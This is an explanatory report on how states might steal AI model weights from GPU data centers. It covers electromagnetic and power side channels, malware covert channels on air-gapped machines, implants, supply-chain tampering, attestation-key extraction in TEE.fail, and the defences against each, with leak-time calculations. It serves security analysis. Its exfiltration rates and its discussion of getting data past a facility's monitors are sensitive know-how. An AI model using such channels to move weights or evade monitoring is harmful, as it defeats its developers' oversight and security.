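### What changes in a data center

A probe over the chip would be hard to place in a modern server. Many AI servers cool each GPU with a cold plate, a metal block carrying liquid, which sits where *Kraken*'s probe was. Removing the plate could overheat the chip and shut it down. A sensor elsewhere on the board might still work, as results from the capacitors on the Jetson Nano show, but somebody would have to install it and get the recordings out.

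Server GPUs are also much larger. The Orin Nano has eight of the processing blocks that make up an NVIDIA GPU, while the RTX 4090 has 128. *BarraCUDA* suggests using several probes at once on such chips. Large language models add to the difficulty because they are usually spread over several GPUs, so each handles only some of the weights.

The metal racks and server cases weaken the signal before it reaches a listener outside. Knowing the inputs is a bigger difficulty. The spy could send prompts to the model as an ordinary customer, but wouldn't normally know which GPU was processing them or what other customers' prompts that GPU was handling in the same batch.

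Emissions from the other GPUs would also interfere. If 100,000 GPUs reached the antenna with equal strength, the emissions of any one would be 50 dB weaker than the rest combined. A bigger dish would fix this only if its beam were narrow enough to separate one rack from the next. At 500 meters and this frequency, a 3-meter dish has a beam roughly 20 meters wide, which covers many racks. Small differences in clock frequency might let a listener pick out one GPU, as van Eck's group did with terminals, but nobody has published measurements from a working GPU hall.

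Researchers have begun to test server GPUs, but for a different purpose. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, studied whether an inspector could check what a GPU was being used for. They clamped a current sensor around the power supply of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. From five-second recordings, their software identified with 97 percent accuracy whether the GPU was training a model, running one or doing something else.

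Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) monitored an H200 in the same way and detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. The signal may even be detectable in the power draw of a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found in simulation that training gives a facility's total power draw a regular rhythm that ordinary use of a model does not.

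A spy could use the same signals to learn when a company is training a model, which may be valuable in itself, but the signals are far too slow to reveal weights. Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the AI signal below about 20 kilohertz. A chip with a 1.5-gigahertz clock goes through 75,000 clock ticks in one cycle of a 20-kilohertz signal, and it can do thousands of multiplications in each tick. An H200 might still leak its weights at higher frequencies. The sensor went up to only 30 megahertz, so it would have missed leakage near the clock frequency, where *Kraken* found it.

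### Learning the signal from an identical machine

Correlation analysis depends on the researcher's model of how bit changes affect the emission. A neural network can instead learn this relationship from examples, and once trained, it may need far less data.

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) used this approach to read the words a language model was writing. They held a magnetic probe under the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, while it ran a version of Llama 3.2 1B. After training on about 85,000 recordings, their system could identify from a single recording which of 50 sensitive words the model had just produced, with 97.2 percent accuracy. For words it had not trained on, it ranked the right one in the top 100 of about 128,000 possibilities 67 percent of the time.

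This was easier than recovering weights because the system had to choose among words and could use the model's published weights to do so. It also read an ordinary processor, not a GPU. But it shows how much preparation can help a listener. Fillo and colleagues also practiced at length on known values before they could recover a weight with 171 traces.

A state could prepare in the same way by buying the same models of GPU and server that its target uses and recording their emissions for as long as it liked. What it learned would then have to work on a different chip of the same model, in a different rack. Neither experiment tested whether it would. Fillo and colleagues practiced on the same board they later attacked, and Alhalawani and colleagues drew their main training and test recordings from the same collection.

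## How long would it take to leak a terabyte of weights?

A listener outside the building has to work out each weight from faint emissions, but a program or device inside that can already read the weights only has to send them out. The time this takes depends on how much data its channel can carry per second. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The four-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes, so leaking it would take 40 percent longer than the times given below.

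### The most a channel can carry

The Shannon–Hartley formula gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry data with almost no errors:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz (the width of the range of frequencies the signal uses), and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, as a plain ratio and not in decibels. Loosely, B sets how many separate pulses a sender can fit into a second, and the logarithm gives the number of bits each pulse can carry before noise makes its possible levels too hard to tell apart. This explanation comes from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI.

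If the signal and the noise are equally strong, a channel 1,000 hertz wide can carry 1,000 bits a second. Making the signal a thousand times stronger, a gain of 30 dB, raises the capacity only to about 10,000 bits a second. Making the channel ten times wider has the same effect, as long as the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. A fast channel therefore usually depends more on a wide band than on a powerful transmitter.

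A signal weaker than the noise can still carry data. If the signal has a hundredth of the noise power, the same 1,000 hertz has a capacity of about 14 bits a second. That is too slow to leak a terabyte, but it could carry a 256-bit key in less than 20 seconds.

### The old operations in bits per second

According to Maneki, the implants in the bugged Moscow typewriters encoded each character in four bits, so a fast typist at five characters a second produced 20 bits a second. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 12,700 years.

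Even if all 16 typewriters the Soviets bugged had been in use for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for the full eight years, they would have sent only about 2.3 gigabytes, less than a quarter of one percent of a terabyte. The real total must have been far smaller, because ten of the 16 shipped in 1982 or later and nobody types without a break.

Teleprinters were about as slow. A machine that took 22 milliseconds for each element sent about six characters, or 30 bits, a second. Bell's engineers recorded for an hour at Varick Street, and an hour of traffic at that rate would fit in 14 kilobytes. These rates were enough because the targets were written messages, and a few kilobytes of diplomatic text can be very valuable.

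Passive extraction from a GPU has so far been even slower. Horvath and colleagues placed a probe on the hardware and recovered 9,564 weights of 16 bits each from ten days of recordings, an average of less than a fifth of a bit per second. The rate could be higher, since the same recordings can be used to recover more weights, but at that average a terabyte would take more than a million years.

### What software can send by itself

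Malware can leak data faster than accidental emissions do because it controls what the machine emits. Several research groups have tested this on computers with no network connection. In each case, someone had to get the malware onto the computer and then put a receiver near the computer or on its wiring.

*ODINI* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that varied a processor's workload, which changed the current it drew and so the magnetic field around it. Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through metal enclosures that block radio, and the researchers picked up the signal from a desktop computer inside such an enclosure. But the method had only 50 hertz of bandwidth. For desktops and servers, the researchers calculated a capacity between about 30 and 300 bits a second, depending on distance. In tests, they reached 40 bits a second without errors only when the sensor was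 within about 5 centimeters. At 1 meter, the rate fell to 1 bit a second.

MIRI lists this result as 40 bits a second at 1.5 meters, which combines the highest rate from one test with the longest distance from another. That matters because the field falls with the cube of the distance, so it loses 18 dB with every doubling, while a radio wave in open air loses 6 dB. A sensor outside the building would have almost no chance of picking up the signal. *MAGNETO* (2018) describes a similar test in which an ordinary smartphone received 5 bits a second within 3 centimeters. The researchers concluded that the method suits only small secrets such as keys and passwords.

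Power cables carry a signal of this kind much farther. Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018), in *PowerHammer*, again varied the processor's workload, but measured the current with a sensor clamped around the cable. They received 1,000 bits a second from a desktop computer without errors. From a server, they received 100 bits a second without errors, but about 5 percent of the bits were wrong at 333 bits a second and about a quarter at 500. The server's 100 bits a second is the better comparison for a data center, and at that rate a terabyte would take about 2,500 years to leak.

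These figures are for a sensor on the computer's own cable. At the building's main electrical panel, where all the other equipment on the circuit adds noise, the desktop transmitted only 10 bits a second, with 4 percent errors. The researchers put the loss on such wiring at about 10 dB per kilometer, so distance was not the main problem.

The same paper suggests that using eight frequencies instead of two would raise the rate to 4,000 bits a second. This looks like a mistake. With eight frequencies, each signal would carry three bits, so a thousand signals a second would give 3,000 bits. By the paper's formula, the eight frequencies would also occupy 35 kilohertz, but the usable band was only 19 kilohertz wide.

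The fastest leaks produced by software have used radio. *BitJabber*, by Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, describes a method that uses the clock that times a computer's memory, which emits a strong radio tone at 800 megahertz on one of the desktops they tested. Reading and writing memory in a regular pattern adds weaker tones beside the main one, and changing the pattern moves them. A program with no special privileges can therefore send data by switching between patterns.

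Manufacturers make this clock's frequency wander slightly to meet limits on radio interference. This spreads the tone over many frequencies, so it is harder to pick out from the noise. Zhan and colleagues reversed the wandering in the receiver, which concentrated the signal again and spread out the unrelated noise.

With two patterns, the researchers sent 100,000 bits a second. With eight patterns, each carrying three bits, they reached 300,000 with an error rate below 1 percent, but the antenna was close to the computer. They also received 100,000 bits a second through a 15-centimeter concrete wall, with the computer half a meter behind it. The signal was usable about 3 meters from a computer in a metal case, and more than 8 meters away when one side of the case was glass.

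The eight patterns took up nearly all of the 25 megahertz that the receiver covered. With signal and noise equally strong, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives a band that wide a capacity of 25 million bits a second, more than 80 times what the researchers achieved. Their rate was limited by how quickly and steadily a program can switch its memory accesses, a limit that a transmitter built for the purpose wouldn't have.

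No one has published a test of any of these three methods on a GPU server. A busy machine would probably be a worse transmitter. Heavy calculation on the same processor sharply increased transmission errors over the power cable, and Zhan and colleagues suggest irregular memory activity as a defense against their method.

### Hardware built to transmit

Some purpose-built transmitters are much faster than any of these programs. MIRI reports that researchers have used ultrasound to send 17 megabits a second through 63.5 millimeters of steel and 2 megabits a second through 50 millimeters of aluminum. In air, ultrasonic transmitters reached 800 kilobits a second at 0.7 meters and 180 kilobits a second at 6 meters. Household modems send several megabits a second over power wiring.

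The tests in metal used gel to couple the transmitters and receivers to clean, flat surfaces. A rack bolted together from many parts would carry sound less well. Sending a signal through a few centimeters of metal would also only get it out of the cabinet, and it would still be on the campus.

Optical fiber is a bigger concern because it is thin enough to hide inside almost any solid object and carries data for kilometers. Some transceivers that connect servers today run at 400 gigabits a second, fast enough to send a terabyte in 20 seconds. A hidden fiber needs a light source at one end, a receiver at the other and an unbroken route between them.

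A fiber already in place can also act as a microphone, because vibration changes the light inside it and equipment at the far end can measure the change. MIRI expects this method to carry megabits a second with optimized hardware. For existing equipment, it gives a bandwidth of 50 kilohertz and a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 dB, measured with a sound source 2 meters from the fiber. By the formula, the capacity is then about 415 kilobits a second. A transmitter touching the fiber would do better, but nobody seems to have tested one for sending data out.

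The survey's estimate for cooling water is weaker. MIRI calculates that an electrical signal could carry hundreds of kilobits a second through a water-filled tube, but the calculation covers only 2 meters of water and includes only the unavoidable thermal noise. Pumps and power supplies would add much more noise.

MIRI collected these figures to study whether inspectors could stop a data center's owner from secretly sending data past their monitors. An owner has time to hide hardware in the building, while a spy has to get it past the owner. The rates are therefore good evidence of how fast a channel can carry data, but not of what a spy could install.

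The table brings these rates together. Its times assume that the channel works without interruption and needs no extra bits to correct errors.

| Data rate | Time for a terabyte | Example at about this rate | Needed inside | Where the receiver was or would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bit/s | 12,700 years | Bugged typewriter, Maneki | Implant | Nearby listening post |
| 40 bit/s | 6,300 years | Magnetic field, Guri and colleagues | Software | Within 5 cm |
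| 1 kbit/s | 250 years | Power cable of a desktop, Guri and colleagues | Software | On the computer's own cable |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | Memory clock, Zhan and colleagues | Software | Next room |
| 300 kbit/s | 10 months | Memory clock, Zhan and colleagues | Software | Close to the computer |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | Slower than a household power-line modem, MIRI | Modem | On the same wiring |
| 17 Mbit/s | 5 days | Ultrasound in steel, MIRI | Ultrasonic transmitter | Other side of 6 cm of steel |
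| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | Well within the capacity of a hidden optical fiber | Light source and fiber | Far end of the fiber |

### Does size protect the weights?

The size of the weights protects them against passive listening and slow software channels. Even at 1,000 bits a second, ten times the server's error-free rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 250 years. No plausible improvement in the sensor would make this practical, because the channels have little bandwidth and a stronger signal adds little capacity.

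The protection is weaker at the speed Zhan and colleagues reached, and it also depends on the model's size. MIRI calculates that a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each would take more than three years to leak at 5 kilobits a second. At 100 kilobits a second it would take 65 days, and compressing the weights to 4 bits each would halve that. A thief may prefer to steal a smaller model within a year rather than spend three years on the largest one.

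Once an implant has a good conductor, the size of the weights hardly matters. At a megabit per second, it could send a terabyte in about three months, and Soviet implants stayed in the Moscow embassy for years. The remaining difficulties are physical, because someone has to install the implant where it can read the weights, connect it to a wire or fiber that leaves the guarded area, and collect the signal at the other end. Filters and transformers between a server rack and the outside world may also block a power-line modem's signal.

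A spy could also use several channels at once. MIRI counts 64 power cables feeding a group of eight server racks. If each cable had 10 kilohertz of usable bandwidth, together they could carry between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits a second, depending on the noise. A terabyte would then take between about three weeks and five months. But the spy would need a sensor on every cable to reach those rates, because farther upstream the cables join and the signals share the capacity of one conductor.

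The same goes for infected servers. A thousand of them, each sending 100 bits a second on its own cable, would match the 100 kilobits a second in the table, but the spy would need a thousand sensors. If the servers shared a single electrical panel, their signals would mostly interfere with one another there. A radio receiver would have to be within a few meters of every server, even if it could tell their signals apart.

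Running a leak for years is less useful for stealing weights than the eight years in Moscow suggest. The typewriters produced something useful every day, while part of a set of weights may be worth little until most of the rest arrives. The defender would also have two and a half years to find the channel. And because the receiver can't request a missing piece, the sender has to add extra bits or repeat data. In the power-cable tests, 12 of every 44 bits were overhead, and those 12 bits could detect an error but not correct it.

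The weights also lose value during the transfer. A leading developer is likely to have replaced the model well before a two-and-a-half-year transfer finishes. The old weights could still be worth having for a state whose own models are further behind than that.

### Secrets small enough to leak slowly

A slow channel is enough to leak a short secret. In the table below, the key size is standard and the other sizes are illustrative.

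| Secret | Size | At 1 bit/s | At 20 bit/s | At 1 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 4 minutes | 13 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Login token | 1 kilobyte | 2 hours | 7 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 3 days | 3 hours | 4 minutes |
| Adapter with 20 million weights at 16 bits | 40 megabytes | 10 years | 6 months | 4 days |

*BeatCoin* (2018) makes this point about cryptocurrency. Some owners keep the private key to their money on a computer with no network connection. Even at the 10 bits a second available at a building's electrical panel, an attacker could leak such a key in seconds or minutes.

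A stolen key to encrypted weights helps only someone who can also get the encrypted file. That file is as large as the weights, so the thief still needs a fast way to get it, such as copying a backup drive or breaching a storage service. An egress limit, a hardware cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time, would slow the theft of encrypted weights as much as unencrypted ones. But a company may guard encrypted copies less carefully because it assumes nobody can read them. Changing the key later doesn't protect a copy the thief already has.

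A spy can use a slow channel, such as a power cable, to steal a working password or login token, then try to log in over the ordinary network and download files at full speed. But tokens expire, administrators can cancel them, and each login may leave a record.

If a company has found a better way to train models, a few pages may be enough to explain it. The company can't revoke the idea once it has been stolen, and the idea stays valuable until rivals discover it or someone publishes it. A spy may not need to target a computer, since researchers also discuss their ideas in rooms where a microphone would work. Using the idea takes chips and skilled staff, which a state with its own AI program would have.

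Adapters are harder to classify. The one in the table would take six months to leak at the typewriters' speed but only about an hour at 100 kilobits a second. An adapter works only with the model it was made for, so stealing one gives the thief the complete system if that model is public but is of little use if the model is secret.

### TEE.fail and the keys that vouch for a machine

Some keys prove a machine's identity instead of unlocking a file. Many server processors offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), which encrypts a customer's memory with keys that the cloud company's software never has. Before sending anything secret, the customer can ask for an attestation, a statement of what software the machine has loaded, with a signature that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

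NVIDIA has extended this protection to its GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), it covers model weights in the processor, in GPU memory and on the links between them, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation passes. A developer can therefore run a secret model on rented machines without trusting the cloud company's software. But this depends on the attestation key, the short secret that signs the statement.

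In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarize an attack they first made public in 2025. They placed a device between a server's memory and its socket and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000, partly from secondhand parts. The processors they tested always encrypt a given value at a given memory address the same way, so an observer can recognize repeated values without decrypting them. The researchers used these repetitions to recover attestation keys from Intel machines that still had fully trusted status.

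With such a key, they could make an unprotected machine look like a genuine TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running programs outside any TEE, by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine. They did not demonstrate stealing a model's weights.

Intel told the researchers that a software update to the processor cannot fix the encryption. Its announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD takes the same view, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to its version, explains that the design trusts whoever hosts the machine not to tamper with it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that a guarded data center resists these attacks better because somebody has to install the device.

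That is true of the machines inside, but a spy may not need to go near them. Chuang and colleagues could use an extracted key to sign false statements for any processor. A state could buy a server of the right type, extract its key at home and pose as a trustworthy machine. A developer's system that sent weights to any machine with a valid attestation might then send them to the spy over an ordinary network connection, and the slow channels in the first table would not matter.

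A developer can prevent this by sending weights only to a list of processors it knows are in secure places. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists or checks on a machine's location. A list doesn't help if the stolen key belongs to a machine on it, and stealing a key doesn't always require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor.

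## Which of these conditions could a state meet at a guarded GPU campus?

A spy with a stolen attestation key may be able to work remotely, but most of the other methods need a person, a device or a receiver close to the machines. The Soviet state could arrange that in Moscow because it hosted the embassy and controlled the neighboring buildings, the customs sheds, the builders and the utilities. A foreign state that wants model weights from a campus in the United States starts without any of that control, but it would have nearly all of it if it hosted an American company's campus.

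### The attacker that SL5 assumes

The US research organization RAND sets out five security levels for AI developers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A system at the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes such an operation is comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Their expertise is years ahead of public research, and they can use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades.

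Most of that budget would go on people. Over four years, $1 billion comes to $250,000 per person per year. Equipment for close access costs much less. The Berlin tunnel's $6.7 million would be roughly $80 million today, and the briefcase-sized radar unit in the NSA catalog cost about $40,000. RAND also points out that a state can use a tool in many operations after paying to develop it once. Such an attacker is more likely to lack access than money.

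### An embassy and a campus

| What the Soviets controlled around the embassy | A foreign state, at a campus in the United States | A host state, at a campus on its own soil |
|---|---|---|
| Neighboring buildings | Can buy or rent, if US authorities don't object | Controls |
| Customs | No, but may control factories that make the parts | Controls |
| Builders | Individual workers or subcontractors at most | Often a company with state backing |
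| Power and telephone lines | No, except by breaking into the utility | Controls or regulates |
| Police | No | Controls |

Police powers make a large difference to how easily a state can spy from a nearby building. The Americans in Moscow could pull a microphone out of their own wall, but they couldn't search the building across the street. In the United States, a campus owner who notices a suspicious antenna next door can call the FBI.

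In one respect, a campus is more exposed than the embassy was. The embassy could replace its typewriters and lock up its cipher machines, but a campus constantly needs new parts, many of them foreign, and people to install them.

### Campuses in the Gulf

The largest campus abroad is in Abu Dhabi, where the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt site in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 leads the consortium, with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported in December that the first two buildings were complete. They will supply 200 megawatts, and Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* names the builder as Khazna, a G42 company. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain intends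 to build more than 6 gigawatts, according to the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

When the host's own company puts up the building, the host has time to hide the hardware during construction, which removes one of the main obstacles to a fast covert channel.

There is no public evidence that the UAE or Saudi Arabia has spied on an AI company this way. Either would have a lot to lose, since the projects depend on American chips and partners. A third state might also recruit among the host's contractors. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, expects data centers outside the West to be especially vulnerable. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret, but warns that weights are much harder to protect where the local intelligence service uses state power on its own soil.

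### Proximity: land, distance and noise

A foreign state can sometimes have a company buy it a place to listen from. In June 2022 MineOne, a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency business, bought 12 acres in Cheyenne, Wyoming. According to a presidential order (govinfo), the land is within a mile of an Air Force base. The base controls nuclear missiles. The site was also next door to a Microsoft data center that supported the Pentagon, The Japan Times (2023) reported. In August 2022, Microsoft's security staff warned the federal committee that reviews foreign investments that China could use the location to "pursue full-spectrum intelligence collection operations."

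According to Fortune (2024), MineOne had not notified the committee of the purchase. In May 2024, 21 months after Microsoft's warning, President Biden ordered the owners to sell. In September, Cowboy State Daily's *Former Chinese Crypto Mine Near Cheyenne Air Force Base* (2024) reported that an American company was taking over.

This case is good evidence that a foreign-owned company could get land beside a sensitive data center and keep it for about two years. It is not evidence of spying, because the order rests on what the owners might do and nobody has published proof that they collected anything. A hall full of mining computers would also have been a poor place for a sensitive receiver, because the computers produce radio noise.

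A large campus can put more distance between its machines and the neighbors. The center of a square campus covering ten square miles is about 2.5 kilometers from the nearest fence. With a 3-meter dish 500 meters from a single GPU in open air, a spy would need an estimated two months of recording to get limited information about a few weights. From 2.5 kilometers, the signal would be 14 dB weaker and the same result would take more than four years.

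The UAE may be giving up some of that distance. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the country is replacing its single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, after Iran named it as a target. The center of a one-square-mile site would be only about 800 meters from the fence, and the recording would take five to six months. But if hardening means thick concrete or earth, it would also weaken radio signals, possibly by more than the shorter distance strengthens them.

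Even a listener at the fence would have to separate one GPU's signal from those of perhaps 100,000 others, which is a bigger obstacle than distance. Getting inside the building would help much more, and some companies make that easy. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes colocation, in which several companies rent racks in the same hall. An American developer's servers may stand inches from those of a Chinese company. Shah and Feldman give no case of theft by such a neighbor. A campus with a single tenant doesn't have this problem, but a developer that rents space abroad might.

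Land near a guarded campus would probably be most useful for receiving signals from an implant, as the Soviets did at their listening post near the embassy.

### Implants: factories, builders and repairs

Soviet intelligence most likely got access to the typewriters while they were in customs. A foreign state can't do that with parts entering the United States, but it may have access to the factory that makes them. In 2024, Harris and Harris toured an AI data center with former special forces operators, who asked, among other things, who had made the fire alarms. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes a former intelligence official who said the only guaranteed defense is to control the entire supply chain, from the mine to the installed component.

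Most foreign parts would be of little use for stealing weights. An implant has to both read the weights and get them out, and many components could do at most one of these. *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a Reuters report of undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made batteries. A radio that uploads 10 megabits a second could send a terabyte in about nine days, but a radio in a battery could send the weights only if something connected it to a machine that holds them. The report is hard to assess because it relies on unnamed people, and Reuters could not find out how many devices they had examined.

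Transformers are a similar case. Harris and Harris write that the vast majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. Popular Information's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* reports that xAI appears to have turned to Chinese components while racing to build its data center. Sabotage is a more realistic worry than spying here, because a transformer handles the campus's electricity and not its data.

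Parts inside the server are more dangerous. A baseboard management controller is a small separate processor that lets administrators monitor and restart a server remotely. According to Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, it works independently of the server's operating system, can change the server's basic software and connects to a separate management network. A compromised controller could therefore have deep access to the server and a way to communicate, though only as far as the management network reaches. According to Harris and Harris, one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of these chips. They expect China to target the company, but the published version of their report gives no evidence that China has succeeded.

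IAPS adds cables and cooling systems to the list of parts that an attacker might alter before installation. Cooling parts can sit next to a GPU, much closer than any antenna outside. But the attacker would still have to work out the weights from emissions.

A factory is also a less precise place to attack than a customs shed. The Soviets could see which typewriters were going to the embassy, but a manufacturer of standard parts may not know which of them will end up next to a valuable model. An attacker could put an implant in every unit, but that would give thousands of other customers a chance to find one. Attackers avoid this problem if the parts are made to order for a particular campus.

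The US government has not settled on a policy. Shah and Feldman write that the Commerce Department drafted a rule to restrict sales of Chinese equipment to US data centers, but that the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026. Other agencies have banned certain foreign-made equipment, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein.

Builders have the best access, as they did at the new Moscow embassy. More recently, Chinese firms built the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia. Baker Institute (2025) retells *Le Monde*'s report that in January 2017 staff there noticed heavy server traffic every night between midnight and 2 a.m. Investigators found that the servers were sending data to Shanghai, and inspectors later found microphones under desks. China denied the story. If it is accurate, the spies took documents over the ordinary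 network and needed hidden devices only to record conversations.

Once a campus is running, people still need access to the machines to repair them. Guo and Tomlinson write that at the largest sites hardware fails daily, and sometimes hourly. Shah and Feldman say that in shared data centers, short-term local contractors often do the work. The NSA thought a skilled technician could bug a typewriter in half an hour, so a repair visit might be long enough to plant a bug if nobody was watching.

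### Illumination: walls and the risk of discovery

Aiming a radio beam at a GPU hall looks the least promising of the four. Someone would first have to plant a reflector, and the signal would have to cross the walls and metal racks twice. Reading the Ethernet test signal from 2.5 kilometers would take about a megawatt, even with 3-meter dishes.

Using a beam is also riskier for a spy at an American campus than it was in Moscow. The Soviets could aim microwaves at the U.S. embassy for decades because the Americans had no authority over the transmitter. The U.S. government licenses domestic transmitters and can shut down unlicensed ones. Abroad, the host government does the licensing, so a campus owner who detected a strong signal might have to ask the spy's own government to explain it.

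Campus offices, where researchers discuss their ideas, are a better target than the GPU halls because speech needs little bandwidth and an office may have windows.

### Conducted paths: power, fiber and water

Part of every campus's grid connection lies outside the fence. A foreign state would have to reach that part secretly, while a host state could ask the utility to install a sensor there. Either might learn from the line when the campus was training a model, but one server's signal would be very faint among all the others.

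One server's signal would be faint in the power draw of a whole campus. As a rough calculation, suppose a 200-megawatt campus has 20,000 servers that each draw 10 kilowatts, and their power draws fluctuate independently by similar amounts. If malware on one server uses its server's fluctuations to send data, the signal would have about 1/20,000 of the noise's power. With 20 kilohertz of bandwidth, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives a capacity of about 1.4 bits a second. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take about 175,000 years, but a 256-bit key would take three minutes. The real rate would be lower, because filters and transformers on the way out would remove part of the signal.

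Fiber is a bigger concern because it carries far more data. Developers increasingly train one model at several sites, and Guo and Tomlinson point out that connecting the sites exposes internal networks to public infrastructure. Former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that even dark fiber, a line leased for one customer's private use, is highly vulnerable to methods that states already have. They gave no public details. Encryption should protect the data itself, so a tap would mainly help someone who also had the keys. Splitting the Abu Dhabi campus into smaller sites would probably put more fiber outside the fences.

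Coolant pipes look less useful. A data center's cooling water usually circulates between the servers and chillers or towers on the same site, so a signal in the water would still be on the campus.

### What the experts say, and how they know

Three reports that policymakers often rely on all describe side channels and hardware supply chains as dangers, but they differ on whether a state could take the weights directly from emanations.

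| Report | Side channels | Hardware supply chain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Many consider direct theft of the weights infeasible; theft of keys is a real danger | States can compromise equipment before it arrives | 32 interviews and published cases |
| IAPS | AI hardware is probably poorly defended; keys are the example it gives | Chinese-made parts are especially risky | Interviews with and input from 21 experts |
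| Harris and Harris | Direct theft is "plausible" under certain conditions | Chinese parts are widespread and allow spying or sabotage | Over 100 interviews and a site visit |

RAND's position fits the published experiments best, but its interviews are less conclusive than a single summary suggests. Side-channel attacks were one of the two topics on which the experts it interviewed differed most, and they disagreed more about highly capable states than about weaker attackers. RAND's public examples of side channels are mostly laboratory work and Cold War history. One of them, a CIA operation with microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy, doesn't match the published accounts of ENGULF, in which MI5 used a telephone inside the embassy.

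RAND's supply-chain evidence is stronger. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which let them read the secrets of dozens of countries. RAND also lists Chinese tampering with server hardware, but only as an allegation.

Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, make the boldest claim. Outsiders can't check it because the passage just before their conclusion about direct theft is redacted. The only indication they felt able to share is a live demonstration that recovered a small AI model's architecture from a machine's power consumption. Maia and colleagues had published a similar result in 2021, and an attacker who knows a model's architecture is far from having its weights. The claim may still be right, since a state could be years ahead of public research, but the published evidence adds little support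 for it.

FAI, a US think tank, finds that outside classified sites, data center standards rarely call for enough control of emanations. Many commercial campuses therefore probably have only the protection that their walls and racks happen to provide.

No theft from an AI data center through emanations appears to be publicly known. Perrigo writes in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that Harris and Harris learned of one attack in which someone stole intellectual property from a leading US company's AI data center, but doesn't say how. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a listener who stays outside leaves no trace on the target's computers, and many of RAND's national security experts said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

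### Would a state bother?

A state with 1,000 experts would probably try a network intrusion or an insider first. In the talk *Security* (May 2025), Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI developers were between levels 2 and 3 on RAND's scale. Level 3 is meant to stop cybercrime groups and insiders, not states. Thiergart also mentioned a Google engineer who had taken more than 500 documents on chip design. If people can still steal secrets that way, a dish outside the fence is a slow and expensive alternative. Boak thought the same about American codes in the 1960s.

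The usual reply is that close access matters more as developers close off the easier routes, as Boak also expected. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the most valuable models on a network with no outside connection. This is more realistic for a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research than for one that sells access to it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes further and argues that proven technology is already good enough to build isolated sites for running models.

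The reply is reasonable, but spies have options other than emanations even when a network is closed. Insiders can still get in. RAND cites a survey by the security company ESET, which found 17 families of malware that had used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. One of RAND's experts said that classified networks of this kind had about 300 unintended communication events a year.

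Closing the network also makes slow channels less useful for stealing weights, because a spy who steals a password through one can no longer use it to log in from abroad. The spy would need a channel fast enough to carry the weights themselves, which in practice means an implant connected to a good conductor that leads out of the building.

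## Which defences remove which condition?

A campus can stop an implant of this kind by finding it or blocking the conductor. Other operations need neither an implant nor a conductor, so each of the main defences works against only some operations.

| Defense | What it takes away from the spy | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Metal shielding | A readable radio signal outside (proximity) and a way in for a beam (illumination) | Leaks at openings; very slow magnetic fields |
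| Filters on power and signal lines | The conducted path through copper | Fluctuations close to the supply frequency |
| Protected cable routes | A place to tap the fiber | Signals hidden in the light itself |
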